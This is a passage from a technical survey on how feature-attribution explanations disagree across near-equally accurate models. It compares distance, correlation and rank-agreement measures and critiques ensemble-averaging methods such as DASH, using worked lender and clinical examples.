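Evidence theory does help here, because each network can leave part of its evidence uncommitted. This lets the maps separate contested pixels from negligible ones, which sign stability alone cannot do. For example, attributions of +0.00001 and −0.00001 would give an uncertainty of nearly 1. But the uncertainty map is misleading by itself. Dubey and colleagues take low uncertainty to mean that the model has enough information to decide, yet uncertainty is only slightly higher for the pixel on which the networks completely disagree than for the one on which they agree. A doctor would need the plausibility map to notice the conflict.

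The two tuning parameters don't work as described. The tanh curve is steepest at zero, but Dubey and colleagues say it stays relatively flat below 0.005, where they treat attributions as noise. With λ = 100, an attribution of 0.005 already gives 0.46 before weighting, so the method doesn't filter out small attributions.

The other parameter is a temperature T. The weights follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $1 + c_j/T$, where $c_j$ is the number of images that network j classified correctly. The paper says that at T = 0.1 the best of three networks, which scores 92%, gets nearly all the weight. But if the other two scored 88% and 90% on 1,000 images, the formula would give the best network about 34% of the weight. Lowering T only makes the weights vary less around each network's share of the correct answers.

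Because the weights add up to 1, belief also has a ceiling that falls as the ensemble grows. When M equally weighted networks all support the diagnosis as strongly as possible, belief is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^M$$

This is 75% for two networks, 70% for three and 65% for ten. Adding a network that fully agrees with the others therefore lowers the reported belief, so belief maps from ensembles of different sizes are not comparable.

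## Comparing whole explanations: distance, correlation and rank

A lender that rejects an applicant usually lists several reasons, strongest first. This list can change even when each attribution on it changes only slightly, so researchers also compare whole rows of the attribution table. They use distances, correlations and rank comparisons, whose results can conflict as sharply as those of the single-feature measures.

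### Four measures on one table

The Euclidean distance between the explanations of members m and n is

$$\lVert \phi_m - \phi_n \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} (\phi_{mj} - \phi_{nj})^2}$$

The average squared distance over all pairs of members is twice the trace of the covariance matrix (computed with M − 1). For the lender's table, this is 2 × 22 = 44. The average therefore gives the same information as the trace, and only the distances between particular pairs add anything new.

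The correlation between two explanations shows whether the same features get high and low attributions in both. To avoid comparing every pair, one can correlate each member's explanation with the mean explanation, which is the average of all rows.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k strongest features, by absolute attribution, that two explanations have in common. It ignores the order within the top k. Rank-biased overlap takes order into account by measuring the overlap $A_\ell$ at every depth ℓ of the two rankings and giving the top positions more weight. In the version that Hwang and colleagues use, it is

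$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^d, \qquad p = 1 - \frac{1}{d}$$

With three features, p is 2/3 and the first position has a weight of 1/3.

| Measure | Members 1 and 2 | Members 3 and 4 | Members 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance in points | 11.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Correlation | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
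| Rank-biased overlap | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

Member 3 is equally far from members 4 and 5, but it ranks all three features in the same order as member 5 and has a different leading feature from member 4. Its attributions also correlate almost perfectly with member 5's, although the two give credit history opposite signs (+2 and −1).

Correlation with the mean explanation can hide disagreement between members. Members 3 and 4 both have a correlation of 0.92 with the mean but only 0.69 with each other, because they differ from the mean in different directions.

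### Agreement on signs and positions

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists when they consider two explanations of one prediction to disagree. Twenty-one (84%) counted different sets of top features as disagreement, 19 (76%) counted different signs, and 18 (72%) counted a different order among the top features. Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

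Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them count the features that appear in both top-k lists and meet a further condition, then divide by k. Here they are for the lender's table with k = 3:

| Measure | Further condition | Members 3 and 4 | Members 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | None | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Same position | 1/3 | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Same sign | 1 | 2/3 |
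| Signed rank agreement | Same position and sign | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Rank agreement is strict. If the top feature drops to fourth place and the next three each move up by one, no feature keeps its position and the score is zero. The remaining two measures, rank correlation and the share of feature pairs in the same order, are less sensitive to such shifts. Both are computed over features that the user selects.

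These comparisons also need a rule for attributions of zero. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which uses agreement between explanations as a training objective, treats zero as a third sign, so two explanations agree on a listed feature's sign if both give it zero.

Of the 25 data scientists, 24 said that the attribution values themselves can't be directly compared between methods such as LIME and SHAP. That is a good reason not to measure the distance between explanations from different methods. It doesn't apply to ensemble members explained by the same method in the same unit, because a gap of 5 points then means the same thing in every row.

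Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied both kinds of measure to near-equal networks that differed only in their starting weights. They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a set of news texts, and concluded that the choice of measure affects the result.

Müller and colleagues' checks on the explainer also show how easily a few extreme values can dominate a distance. When they reran Kernel SHAP on the same network with 25 samples, the default in the Captum library, the average distance between runs on the breast cancer data was about 83,000, compared with 0.2 for 125 samples. The data have 30 features, so 25 samples are probably too few to determine all the coefficients. They used 300 samples to compare models, but some distances still exceeded 1, and they divided all the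 distances by the largest, which means one extreme pair can make every other pair look similar.

### Swapped words and constant shifts

In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025) looked for cases where a measure fails to detect an obvious difference. They trained 200 copies of the French language model CamemBERT with different seeds on the news-or-opinion task described earlier. They kept the 100 most accurate, the best and worst of which did not differ significantly in accuracy, and explained only texts that all 100 put in the same class. Each explanation gives every word a relevance score, so the result is an attribution table with words as features.

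Their signal-to-noise ratio is not the one used elsewhere here, which divides the absolute mean of one feature's attribution by its standard deviation. It is a ratio of two variances and gives one number for a whole text:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{words}}\bigl(\text{mean over models}\bigr)}{\text{mean over words of } \mathrm{Var}_{\text{models}}}$$

The numerator is large when the mean explanation clearly separates important words from unimportant ones. The denominator is the average attribution variance. For the lender's table, the ratio is 12.7/5.9 = 2.2.

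Bogaert and colleagues present their cases as plots. The numbers below reproduce them with two models and four words:

| Case | Model A | Model B | Their SNR | Average correlation with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 4, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Models exchange their scores for words 2 and 4 | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 1, 4, 1, 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Original with A raised and B lowered by 5 | 8, 9, 8, 9 | −4, −3, −4, −3 | 0.007 | 1 |

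After the exchange, the models disagree about which words matter most. The correlation reflects this disagreement, but the ratio doesn't, because each word still has the same two scores and therefore the same mean and variance. After the constant shift, the ratio falls sharply but the correlation stays at 1, even though the two models now give every word opposite signs.

A pure shift is impossible for SHAP if two members make the same prediction from the same base value, because their attributions must have the same total. A shift combined with a change of scale is still possible. The explanations (12, 4, −1) and (8.5, 4.5, 2) both add up to 15 and correlate perfectly, but the attributions for credit history have opposite signs. A study that reports only correlations therefore needs to check the signs as well.

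Bogaert and colleagues recommend the correlation for comparing texts, models and settings, and box plots for examining single words, because averaging the variance over words hides which words are unstable. A member's correlation with the mean is biased upward if that member is included in the mean, so they compute the mean from 90% of the models and correlate it with the other 10%, in rotation. This bias is large in small tables. In the lender's table, member 1 has a correlation of 0.72 with the mean of all five members but only 0.51 with the mean of the other four.

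To average the correlations $\rho_i$ and attach a confidence interval, they first transform them so that they are roughly normally distributed:

$$F_i = \operatorname{arctanh}(\rho_i), \qquad \tanh\!\left(\bar F \pm \frac{2\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}\right)$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the $F_i$. For the lender's table, comparing each member with the mean of the other four gives an average of 0.84 and an interval from 0.67 to 0.93.

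On a 51-word text, explanations were much more stable when only the model's final classification layers had been trained. Across these 100 models, only ten different words ranked among the seven most relevant. When the whole network had been trained, most of the 51 words ranked in the top seven for at least one model. Bogaert and colleagues expected explanations to be more stable in the first case because far fewer weights can vary. They also point out that a low average correlation may hide groups of models with very similar explanations. The mean explanation could then resemble none of the individual ones.

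### A small distance with a different leading feature

Hwang and colleagues report the sharpest conflict between distance and rank. On the Give Me Some Credit data, the distance between two explanations of the same applicant exceeded a random baseline in about 0% of comparisons. The difference between their top three features exceeded its own baseline in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and how background rows were drawn. These runs vary the explainer and keep the model fixed, so they measure sampling noise rather than disagreement between near-equal models.

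The baseline for distance imagines two unrelated explanations that each divide a total attribution of T = 0.4 (40 percentage points) at random among the d features. The division follows a Dirichlet distribution in which r leading features receive a share ρ on average, and a larger κ keeps the shares closer to their averages. Let $a_j$ be the average share of feature j, which is ρ/r for a leading feature and (1 − ρ)/(d − r) for any other. The expected squared distance is then

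$$\frac{2T^2\,\bigl(1-\sum_{j=1}^{d} a_j^2\bigr)}{\kappa+1}$$

Hwang and colleagues try ρ from 0.6 to 0.8 and κ from 5 to 15, and use the lowest resulting distance as the threshold. For the ten features of the Give Me Some Credit dataset, with r = 3, the threshold is 0.125, or 12.5 points.

That is a very lenient threshold for these data. Only 6.7% of the borrowers had serious payment problems, so most predictions are probably low and most attributions small. The distance between two explanations cannot exceed the sum of their total absolute attributions. If an applicant's absolute attributions total 6 points in each run, the two explanations are at most 12 points apart, even if they are exact opposites, and cannot reach the threshold. The 40-point total is an average over all four datasets, and the baseline does not adjust it for each applicant.

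A test with smaller background samples supports this reading. With 25 background rows, up to 32% of comparisons exceeded the distance threshold for a transformer network on the ACS Income data, where 43.7% of people belong to the positive class, but none did on Give Me Some Credit. The 0% therefore depends heavily on the baseline, and a total matched to each applicant would be a fairer test.

The baseline for rankings is the Mallows model, which starts from a central ranking and makes every other ranking less likely the more pairs of features it reverses:

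$$P(\pi) \propto q^{\,\text{number of reversed pairs}}$$

Hwang and colleagues simulate pairs of rankings with q = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, compute the average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard similarity) between their top three features, and again use the lowest average as the threshold. This threshold is 0.298 for German Credit. Replacing one of the three features gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5, so any change in which features make the top three exceeds the threshold, and the 10% to 65% is how often such a change occurred.

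It also isn't high relative to the baseline. Under the Mallows model, about 57% of ranking pairs have different top-three sets at q = 0.3, and 73% at q = 0.4. Most of the observed rates are no higher than these. The contrast between 0% and 65% exaggerates the conflict, because it compares a distance that many applicants may be unable to reach with a change of a single feature.

One result shows, without any baseline, that the conflict is real. For the transformer with randomly drawn background rows, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of run pairs on Give Me Some Credit, compared with 4.4% on German Credit and 5.9% on the diabetes data. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many features in Give Me Some Credit have attributions of similar size, so small fluctuations can reorder them. If so, either order may describe the model almost equally well, but a lender that prints the main reason first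 would still send different letters depending on the run.

Feature rankings are much less stable for some individuals than for the typical one. For Alice, the rejected applicant in the German Credit example, credit history ranked anywhere from third to eleventh over five runs. No feature was in her top three in four or more of those runs, whereas the median applicant in the same data had three such features.

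### How often two features change places

Whether two features swap places depends on the gap between them and on how much that gap varies. Caraker and colleagues derive the flip rate from these two quantities. Let D be the importance of feature j minus that of feature k in one model, with mean Δ > 0 and standard deviation σ over the models. If D is normally distributed, the share of models that reverse the average order is

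$$P(D<0) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is the earlier formula for sign stability applied to a difference, so σ² is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. In the lender's table, the debt ratio leads income by 1 point on average, and the variance of the difference is 8 + 8 + 14.4 = 30.4, so σ is 5.5. The average lead divided by σ is 0.18, which gives a predicted flip rate of 43%. Income ranks first in two of the five members (40%).

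Caraker and colleagues compared the formula with observed flip rates for 1,325 correlated feature pairs from six datasets, using global importance:

| Gap divided by noise | Feature pairs | Observed flip rate | Predicted flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 674 | 18.0% | 40.1% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 261 | 22.9% | 22.7% |
| 1 to 1.28 | 99 | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1.96 to 3 | 115 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
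| 3 or more | 113 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The formula works well for ratios above 0.5 but predicts more than twice the observed rate below that, where half of the pairs lie. Caraker and colleagues call this conservative, because the formula flags too many pairs rather than too few. But the observed rate is lower in the first row than in the second, which cannot happen if all the differences are normal. One possible cause is pairs of features that both have zero importance in most models. Their average gap is tiny, but their order rarely reverses because ties are not reversals. A single outlying model can also inflate σ, as in the earlier example with one extreme member out of 100.

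For distributions that are not normal, Caraker and colleagues offer the Berry-Esseen bound on the formula's error, $0.4748\,\gamma/\sigma^3$, where γ is the average cubed absolute deviation. Since γ is never smaller than σ³, the bound is always at least 47 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful for a rate that usually lies between 0% and 50%. Cantelli's inequality, used earlier for signs, is more informative. It shows that for a ratio r, the flip rate is at most 1/(1 + r²) whatever the distribution.

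The share of models that reverse the average order is not the chance that two retrained models disagree. If that share is p, two independent models order the features differently with probability 2p(1 − p):

| Share of models with the minority order | Chance that two models disagree |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 25% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 50% |

Caraker and colleagues use "flip rate" for both the minority share and the share of pairs that disagree. Their survey of public datasets counts the minority share, but their highest rates for 50 XGBoost models, about 51%, must be pairwise disagreement, because a minority share cannot exceed 50%. If the models split 25 to 25, 625 of the 1,225 pairs disagree, or 51%. A 10% cut-off is therefore almost twice as strict for pairwise disagreement as for the minority share.

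The confusion also affects their estimate of how many feature pairs two independently trained models will order differently on the breast cancer data. For pairs in different correlated groups, they use the one-model formula, which predicts 26.8 pairs, but they observed 36.6. The two-model formula, 2p(1 − p), lies between p and 2p, so it would predict between 26.8 and 53.6 pairs, which is consistent with the observation.

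### How many models it takes to certify an order

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether two features are tied on average or separated by a gap of at least Δ. Each trained model gives one noisy observation of the gap. Caraker and colleagues prove that any procedure that is right at least two thirds of the time in both cases needs at least

$$M \ge \frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed gaps and limits how well M observations can separate two distributions whose means differ by Δ. Its own steps support a larger constant, 4/9. Practical methods need many more models:

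| Requirement | Multiple of σ²/Δ² | Models if Δ/σ = 0.5 | Models if Δ/σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published lower bound | 0.125 | 1 | 6 |
| Lower bound with the constant 4/9 | 0.44 | 2 | 20 |
| Average over the models has the right order with 95% probability | 2.71 | 11 | 121 |
| Test at the 5% level detects the gap two thirds of the time | 5.7 | 23 | 254 |

Caraker and colleagues estimate a ratio of 0.15 for worst perimeter and worst area in the breast cancer data. Halving the ratio quadruples every figure.

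They conclude that no method can certify stability with fewer models, even one that uses gradients or the curvature of the loss. But the proof covers only methods that assess a pair by training models and reading their attributions. It doesn't cover standard errors in linear regression, for example, which estimate from a single fit how much the coefficients would vary with new data.

Individual models also may not share the average order. The test statistic is $Z = \sqrt{M}\,\Delta/\sigma$, computed with estimates of $\Delta$ and $\sigma$. Caraker and colleagues treat a pair as stable once Z reaches 1.96, and give its flip rate as at most 2.5% plus a correction that shrinks as M grows. But at Z = 1.96, their formula for the flip rate, $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$, gives 19% with 5 models, 35% with 25 and 42% with 100. With enough models, a test can detect a gap so small that retraining reverses the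 order almost half the time. An auditor who wants a stable order should therefore estimate the flip rate directly.

Small samples can also overstate instability. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets and called a dataset unstable if any pair of correlated features had a minority share above 10%, meaning at least 3 of the 20 models. They classified 52 datasets (68%) as unstable. They consider this figure conservative because a pair with a true share of 10% passes the cut-off only 32% of the time. But a pair with a true share of 5% still passes 7.5% of the time, and one passing pair is enough to classify a dataset as unstable. If every dataset had 30 independent pairs with a true share of 5%, at least one pair would pass in about 90% of datasets. They found instability in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of larger ones, which may be partly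 because more pairs were tested in the larger datasets.

### When the list of top features stays the same

Many explanations list only the top features. For lists with just enough features to reach a share τ of the total absolute attribution, *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* measures how strongly repeated runs of an explainer support a particular list h. It compares the odds of the list after the runs with the odds before them:

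$$\text{weight of evidence} = \ln\frac{P(h\mid \text{runs})}{1-P(h\mid \text{runs})} - \ln\frac{P(h)}{1-P(h)}$$

The first probability is the share of runs that produce exactly this list. The second is $2^{-k}$ for a list of k features, as if a coin flip decided whether each feature was relevant. The same calculation works for ensemble members. With τ = 70%, members 3, 4 and 5 of the lender's table list both income and the debt ratio, member 1 lists only income and member 2 only the debt ratio. The list of two features has a share of 3/5 and a prior probability of 1/4, so its weight of evidence is ln 1.5 − ln(1/3) = 1.5. If all members gave the same list, the weight would be infinite regardless of the number of members.

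The paper's result that low variances fix the length of the list, mentioned earlier, also requires a margin. With the features ordered by average share, the result assumes that the first k shares total at least τ + δ on average, while the first k − 1 total at most τ − δ. If the variances of the first k shares add up to no more than εδ²/2, the list has k features with probability at least 1 − ε, because neither total is then likely to move by as much as δ, which it would have to do to cross τ.

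Besides the contradiction between independent attributions and a fixed total described earlier, the proof has a second gap. It follows the features in their average order, but each run lists its own strongest features first, so another feature could reach τ alone. The idea survives with a different bound. Since the shares always add up to 1, no group of features can gain or lose more than half the total absolute change. If that half is below δ, the number of listed features cannot change, and for d features with variances $\sigma_j^2$ this gives

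$$P(\text{number changes}) \le \frac{d}{4\delta^2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma_j^2$$

without assuming independence. The bound is loose. For the lender's table with τ = 70%, the margin is 0.21 and the variances of the shares add up to 0.055, so the bound is 96%, although the number changes in only two of the five members. It is useful mainly when the variances are very small compared with the margin.

Members 1 and 2 each list one feature, but the features differ, so a fixed number of features does not guarantee a fixed list. The list stays the same only if every listed feature stays ahead of every unlisted one. The paper gives an upper bound of $(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)/(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2$ on the probability that feature $i$, which has the higher mean, falls behind feature $j$, again assuming independence. This bound is the inverse square of the gap-to-noise ratio in the flip-rate formula. At a ratio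 of 2, the bound is 25%, whereas the probability under a normal distribution is 2.3%.

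## Merging the members' explanations into one

A lender cannot send a rejected applicant five different explanations, so it has to merge the rows of the attribution table, usually by averaging each column. Here the averages are +7 for income, +8 for the debt ratio and 0 for credit history, which add up to 15 points, as each row does.

### Agreement among members and stability of the average

How closely the members agree is a separate question from how much their average would change if the lender rebuilt the whole ensemble. Five copies of member 1 agree perfectly, but a rebuilt ensemble might consist of five copies of member 2, and the order of income and the debt ratio would reverse. Conversely, members that disagree widely can have a very stable average. If M members are independent and a feature's attribution has variance s² over all the models the procedure could produce, the variance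 of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\phi_j) = \frac{s_j^2}{M}$$

because the variance of the sum is M times s² and dividing the sum by M divides its variance by M². For income, the estimate of s² is 10, so single models have a standard deviation of 3.2 points. An average over five models has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and one over 100 models has 0.3. The 100 models still disagree with each other as much as the five do.

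The formula covers only the sources of variation that the lender redraws for each member. In the earlier example with two datasets and two seeds, averaging M seeds on one dataset reduces the variance between seeds to 0.01/M but leaves the variance of 0.04 between datasets unchanged. With 25 seeds, the total standard deviation falls only from 0.22 to 0.20. The average could therefore stay almost the same when the lender reruns the training but change considerably with a new sample of applicants.

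A stable average can also hide attributions with opposite signs. If a feature has an attribution of +10 points in half of all retrained models and −10 in the other half, the average over 100 models has a standard deviation of 1 point. It therefore usually lies within 2 points of zero, and adding models brings it closer. An attribution near zero is correct for an ensemble that averages its members' predictions, because the opposing effects cancel out, but it is wrong for every individual member. Whether the average is a suitable explanation depends on whether the ensemble or a single member is used to make decisions.

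### When the average explains the ensemble

Shaikhina and colleagues proved that if an ensemble averages its members' outputs, its Shapley values are the averages of the members' Shapley values. This holds because the Shapley formula only multiplies differences in v by fixed weights and adds them up, so averaging v over the members averages the result. In tests with 10 to 100 neural networks, the ensemble's Shapley values matched the members' averages to five decimal places.

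The same holds for any explanation method that is linear in the model's output, including integrated gradients. For sampled attributions, it also requires using the same random seed for every member, as Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial order*. Averaging attributions in log-odds explains the average log-odds, not the average probability. If two members predict 50% and 99%, their average log-odds correspond to a probability of 91%, but their average probability is 74.5%.

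Majority voting breaks the rule because a vote is not an average. Suppose members A and B refuse every applicant with a low income, and member C refuses every applicant with a high debt ratio. Half of all applicants have a low income, half have a high debt ratio, and the two are independent. These are the attributions for an applicant with both, in percentage points of the probability of refusal:

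| | Income | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | +50 | 0 |
| Member B | +50 | 0 |
| Member C | 0 | +50 |
| Average of the members | +33 | +17 |
| Majority vote | +50 | 0 |

A and B always outvote C, so the debt ratio never affects the decision, yet the average attributes a third of the refusal to it. The average correctly explains the share of members that vote to refuse, but a lender that decides by majority should run the explainer on the majority vote itself.

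If a more robust summary replaces the mean, the attributions' total may also no longer match the ensemble's output. The medians in the lender's table are 6, 8 and −1, which add up to 13 points instead of 15.

### Early results with neural networks

Black and colleagues studied averaged attributions in 2021 alongside their selective ensembles. They trained 500 networks for each of five tabular datasets and 200 for each of two image datasets, varying the starting weights, and repeated this with a single training row left out each time. Their attributions were gradients of the prediction. To show how little single networks agreed, they compared different networks' attributions for one input with one network's attributions for different inputs. The rank correlations for networks with different starting weights were:

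| Dataset | Same input, different networks | Different inputs, same network |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| German Credit | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Seizure | 0.32 | 0.29 |

On the seizure data, explanations of the same input from two networks were hardly more alike than one network's explanations of unrelated inputs. On German Credit, two networks shared on average only 1.4 of their five strongest features.

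Black and colleagues report that averaging the attributions of up to 20 networks doubled agreement on their main metrics, on average. Selective ensembles agreed even more on datasets where they often abstained, such as German Credit. But abstaining raises the average by leaving out difficult applicants, whose explanations don't become more consistent.

The results for predictions were stronger. For 57% of German Credit test applicants, at least two of 24 single networks disagreed, whereas no two selective ensembles of ten or more networks gave opposite answers on any dataset. The paper's theorem limits the chance that a selective ensemble returns a class other than the one retrained networks most often choose, but it does not cover attributions. The averaged gradients explain the average score for the winning class rather than the vote, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere because a tiny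 change in an input rarely changes which class wins.

In 2023, Ley and colleagues tested whether ensembles could give applicants consistent explanations when many networks are equally good. For each of five financial datasets, they formed 50 ensembles of up to 20 networks from the 1,000 they had trained, using no network in more than one ensemble, and compared all 1,225 pairs of ensembles. Their strictest measure for the top features, signed-set agreement, is the share of cases in which two explanations have the same five strongest features with the same signs, in any order. With gradients as attributions, median agreement on Give Me Some Credit rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for ensembles of 20. On a home equity loan dataset, it was about 0% for single networks, and ensembles needed 12 networks to reach about 40%.

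Ley and colleagues also looked for ways to train fewer networks. One method adds random noise to a trained network's weights many times and averages the outputs of the noisy copies. Another, based on what researchers call mode connectivity, trains a path of similarly accurate networks between two endpoints and averages networks along it. With DeepSHAP and four trained networks per ensemble, signed-set agreement was:

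| Dataset | Single networks | Average of four | Four with both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | 18% | 39% | 55% |
| German Credit | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| Default Credit | 29% | 54% | 58% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 39% | 60% | 62% |

Plain averaging helped on all four datasets, but the extra methods made a large difference only on the home equity loan data. That gain may be somewhat overstated, because Ley and colleagues chose the amount of noise that maximised agreement without reducing accuracy by more than 1%. In some of their tests, agreement kept rising while the noise made the networks less accurate.

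Explanations often agreed on the signs of all features only on the datasets with few features. On Give Me Some Credit, which has 10 features, two four-network averages agreed on every sign in 58% of cases, compared with 39% for single networks. On the home equity loans, which have 23, the figures were 9% and 2%. All the networks trained on the same rows in the same order, so the results show stability only across different starting weights.

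### Stable predictions from members that disagree

*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) found that an ensemble's predictions were very stable although its members' SHAP values varied widely. The study trained 200 networks on bootstrap samples and measured how far a model's predictions lay from the median prediction of such networks. The bagged ensemble, which averages the networks' predictions, had the smallest distance on all three clinical datasets. As the study acknowledges, this result largely follows from how stability was measured, because the mean and median of the same predictions are usually close.

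The study concludes that bagging achieves this stability but makes the model harder to interpret, since each member uses the predictors differently. But the ensemble averages its members' outputs, so the average of their SHAP values explains it exactly. If someone redrew all 200 bootstrap samples from the same data, the standard deviation of those averages would be only about a fourteenth of a single member's. The disagreement among members that appears as long tails in their attributions is therefore not evidence that the ensemble's own explanation is unstable.

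As an alternative, the study trains one network with a penalty for departing from the bootstrap networks' predictions. Compared with an ordinary network, this reduced the average distance from 0.059 to 0.019 on data from heart attack patients and from 0.088 to 0.057 on the Framingham data. The network gives one explanation for each patient, but retraining could still change that explanation. On the three datasets, the rank correlations between this network's SHAP values and those of an ordinary network were 0.86, 0.92 and 0.53. Showing that the explanations are stable would require comparing them with those of rebuilt copies of the same network.

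### An impossibility theorem for rankings

Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are correlated and interchangeable, no ranking can meet three requirements at once:

| Requirement | Definition |
|---|---|
| Faithful | If feature j is more important than feature k in a model, the ranking puts j above k |
| Stable | The ranking is the same for every retrained model |
| Complete | The ranking puts every pair of features in order |

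The proof also assumes that j is more important than k in some model and less important in another. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of them.

The argument is valid, but with these definitions it doesn't need completeness. Faithfulness to one model requires ranking j above k, and the other model requires the reverse, so no stable ranking can be faithful to both. A tie would also be unfaithful. Completeness matters only under a weaker definition of faithfulness, which lets a ranking leave a pair undecided as long as it never contradicts a model. Caraker and colleagues use this weaker definition when they calculate how often a ranking is unfaithful, and it makes ties a solution.

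The theorem also does not depend on how often the order reverses, since one exceptional model is enough. To show that reversals are common, Caraker and colleagues add several premises about symmetry, and each is open to objection:

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| Exchanging the two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged | Correlated features are rarely this similar. Income and the debt ratio, for example, measure different things |
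| For every model, the model class contains a version with the two features exchanged | Restrictions on how each feature may enter the model can exclude that version |
| The training procedure favours neither feature | A lender can build in a preference, such as using income whenever the two are equally useful |
| The two features practically never have exactly equal importance | Sparse models can ignore both. Their own formula for boosted trees gives ties in a third of models for groups of three features |

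Under these premises, each order occurs in half of all retrained models, provided each model is trained on new data. If only the seed changes, one feature may rank higher in most models, because a single training sample is never perfectly symmetric.

Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as a way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, but the symmetry argument does not use correlation. Two uncorrelated features with the same distribution and effect would also each rank higher half the time. Correlation matters mainly because it lets features with unequal effects swap ranks. In their simulations with equal effects, the flip rate was about 50% at every correlation from 0.5 to 0.99. With effects of 1.1 and 0.9, it was 0% at a correlation of 0.5 and 50% at 0.99. For the same unequal effects at a correlation of 0.9, one of their tables gives 48% and another gives 0%, so it is unclear how unequal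 the effects of two strongly correlated features must be for their ranking to be stable.

### What averaging gives up

Caraker and colleagues propose DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which averages each feature's global importance over M retrained models. It changes the explanation but not the deployed model. They say DASH gives up completeness, because interchangeable features have the same expected importance and therefore tie.

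In a real ensemble, however, two features' averages almost never match exactly. If the features are interchangeable, each is equally likely to have the larger average, whether the ensemble has five models or 5,000. Identifying ties therefore requires another rule, such as treating two features as tied unless the gap between their averages is statistically significant. At the 5% level, this rule would still rank one feature above the other in about one in 20 tied pairs.

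In a comparison on synthetic data by Caraker and colleagues, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate for pairs of correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%, but it ranked every pair, with no ties. A method that left a pair unranked when the features' confidence intervals overlapped had flip rates of 0.2–3.1%, but it ranked only about 55% of the pairs.

When the features are not quite interchangeable, the averaged ranking is instead unfaithful to some of the models. For worst perimeter and worst area in the breast cancer data, the flip-rate formula implies that about 44% of models rank the two features in the opposite order from the average. A lender that deployed such a model would give applicants a feature ranking that does not match the model's own.

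DASH also doesn't describe a model that averages the members' predictions, because it averages absolute values. The feature whose attributions have opposite signs in two camps of members would have a DASH importance of 10, although it has no effect on the averaged prediction.

Caraker and colleagues call the mean optimal because no unbiased estimate from M models can have a variance below σ²/M. That bound is correct when importance is normally distributed, in which case the median needs 57% more models to be as stable as the mean. The median can be better for long-tailed distributions, and it is also less sensitive to failed training runs, which could shift the mean substantially.

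### Why the flip rate reached zero at 50 models

Caraker and colleagues report that the flip rate for worst perimeter and worst area falls to zero when DASH averages 50 models. The table compares their figures with the chance that two ensembles of newly trained models would disagree, assuming normal distributions and their ratio of 0.15:

| Models per ensemble | Reported flip rate | Expected for new ensembles |
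|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 49% |
| 2 | 47% | 49% |
| 5 | 44% | 47% |
| 10 | 45% | 43% |
| 25 | 30% | 35% |
| 50 | 0% | 25% |

The ensembles all came from the same 50 trained models, which almost certainly explains why no pair of 50-model ensembles disagreed. If no model can appear twice in an ensemble, only one ensemble of 50 is possible, so every pair compares that ensemble with itself. If models could appear more than once, ensembles of 50 would differ, and about a quarter of the pairs should still disagree.

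Other figures in the paper support this reading. Its formula requires about 120 models for the average to have the right order with 95% probability. With 50 models, the test statistic is $0.15\sqrt{50} = 1.06$, well below the 1.96 required for a stable pair, so the pair would count as a tie under the paper's own rule. Yet Caraker and colleagues describe the result as finding the true order. A fair test needs many more models than one ensemble contains. Ley and colleagues, for example, used 50 ensembles of 20 networks each, with no network in more than one ensemble.

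### Keeping only what all good models share

Laberge and colleagues rank one feature above another only if that order holds in every good model, rather than averaging the attributions. The result is a partial order, which can leave some pairs unordered. Their paper is an early version of *Partial Order in Chaos*, whose rule for signs also requires all good models to agree. In the lender's table, credit history has a smaller absolute attribution than income and the debt ratio in all five members, so it ranks below both. The order of income and the debt ratio differs between members, so those two remain unordered, whereas the averages put the debt ratio first by a single point.

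To allow for explainer noise, Laberge and colleagues compute a confidence interval for each attribution. They count a model as supporting an order between two features only if the intervals for the features' absolute attributions do not overlap. Adding a model can then remove an order but never reverse it. With averaged attributions, new members can change which feature ranks first.

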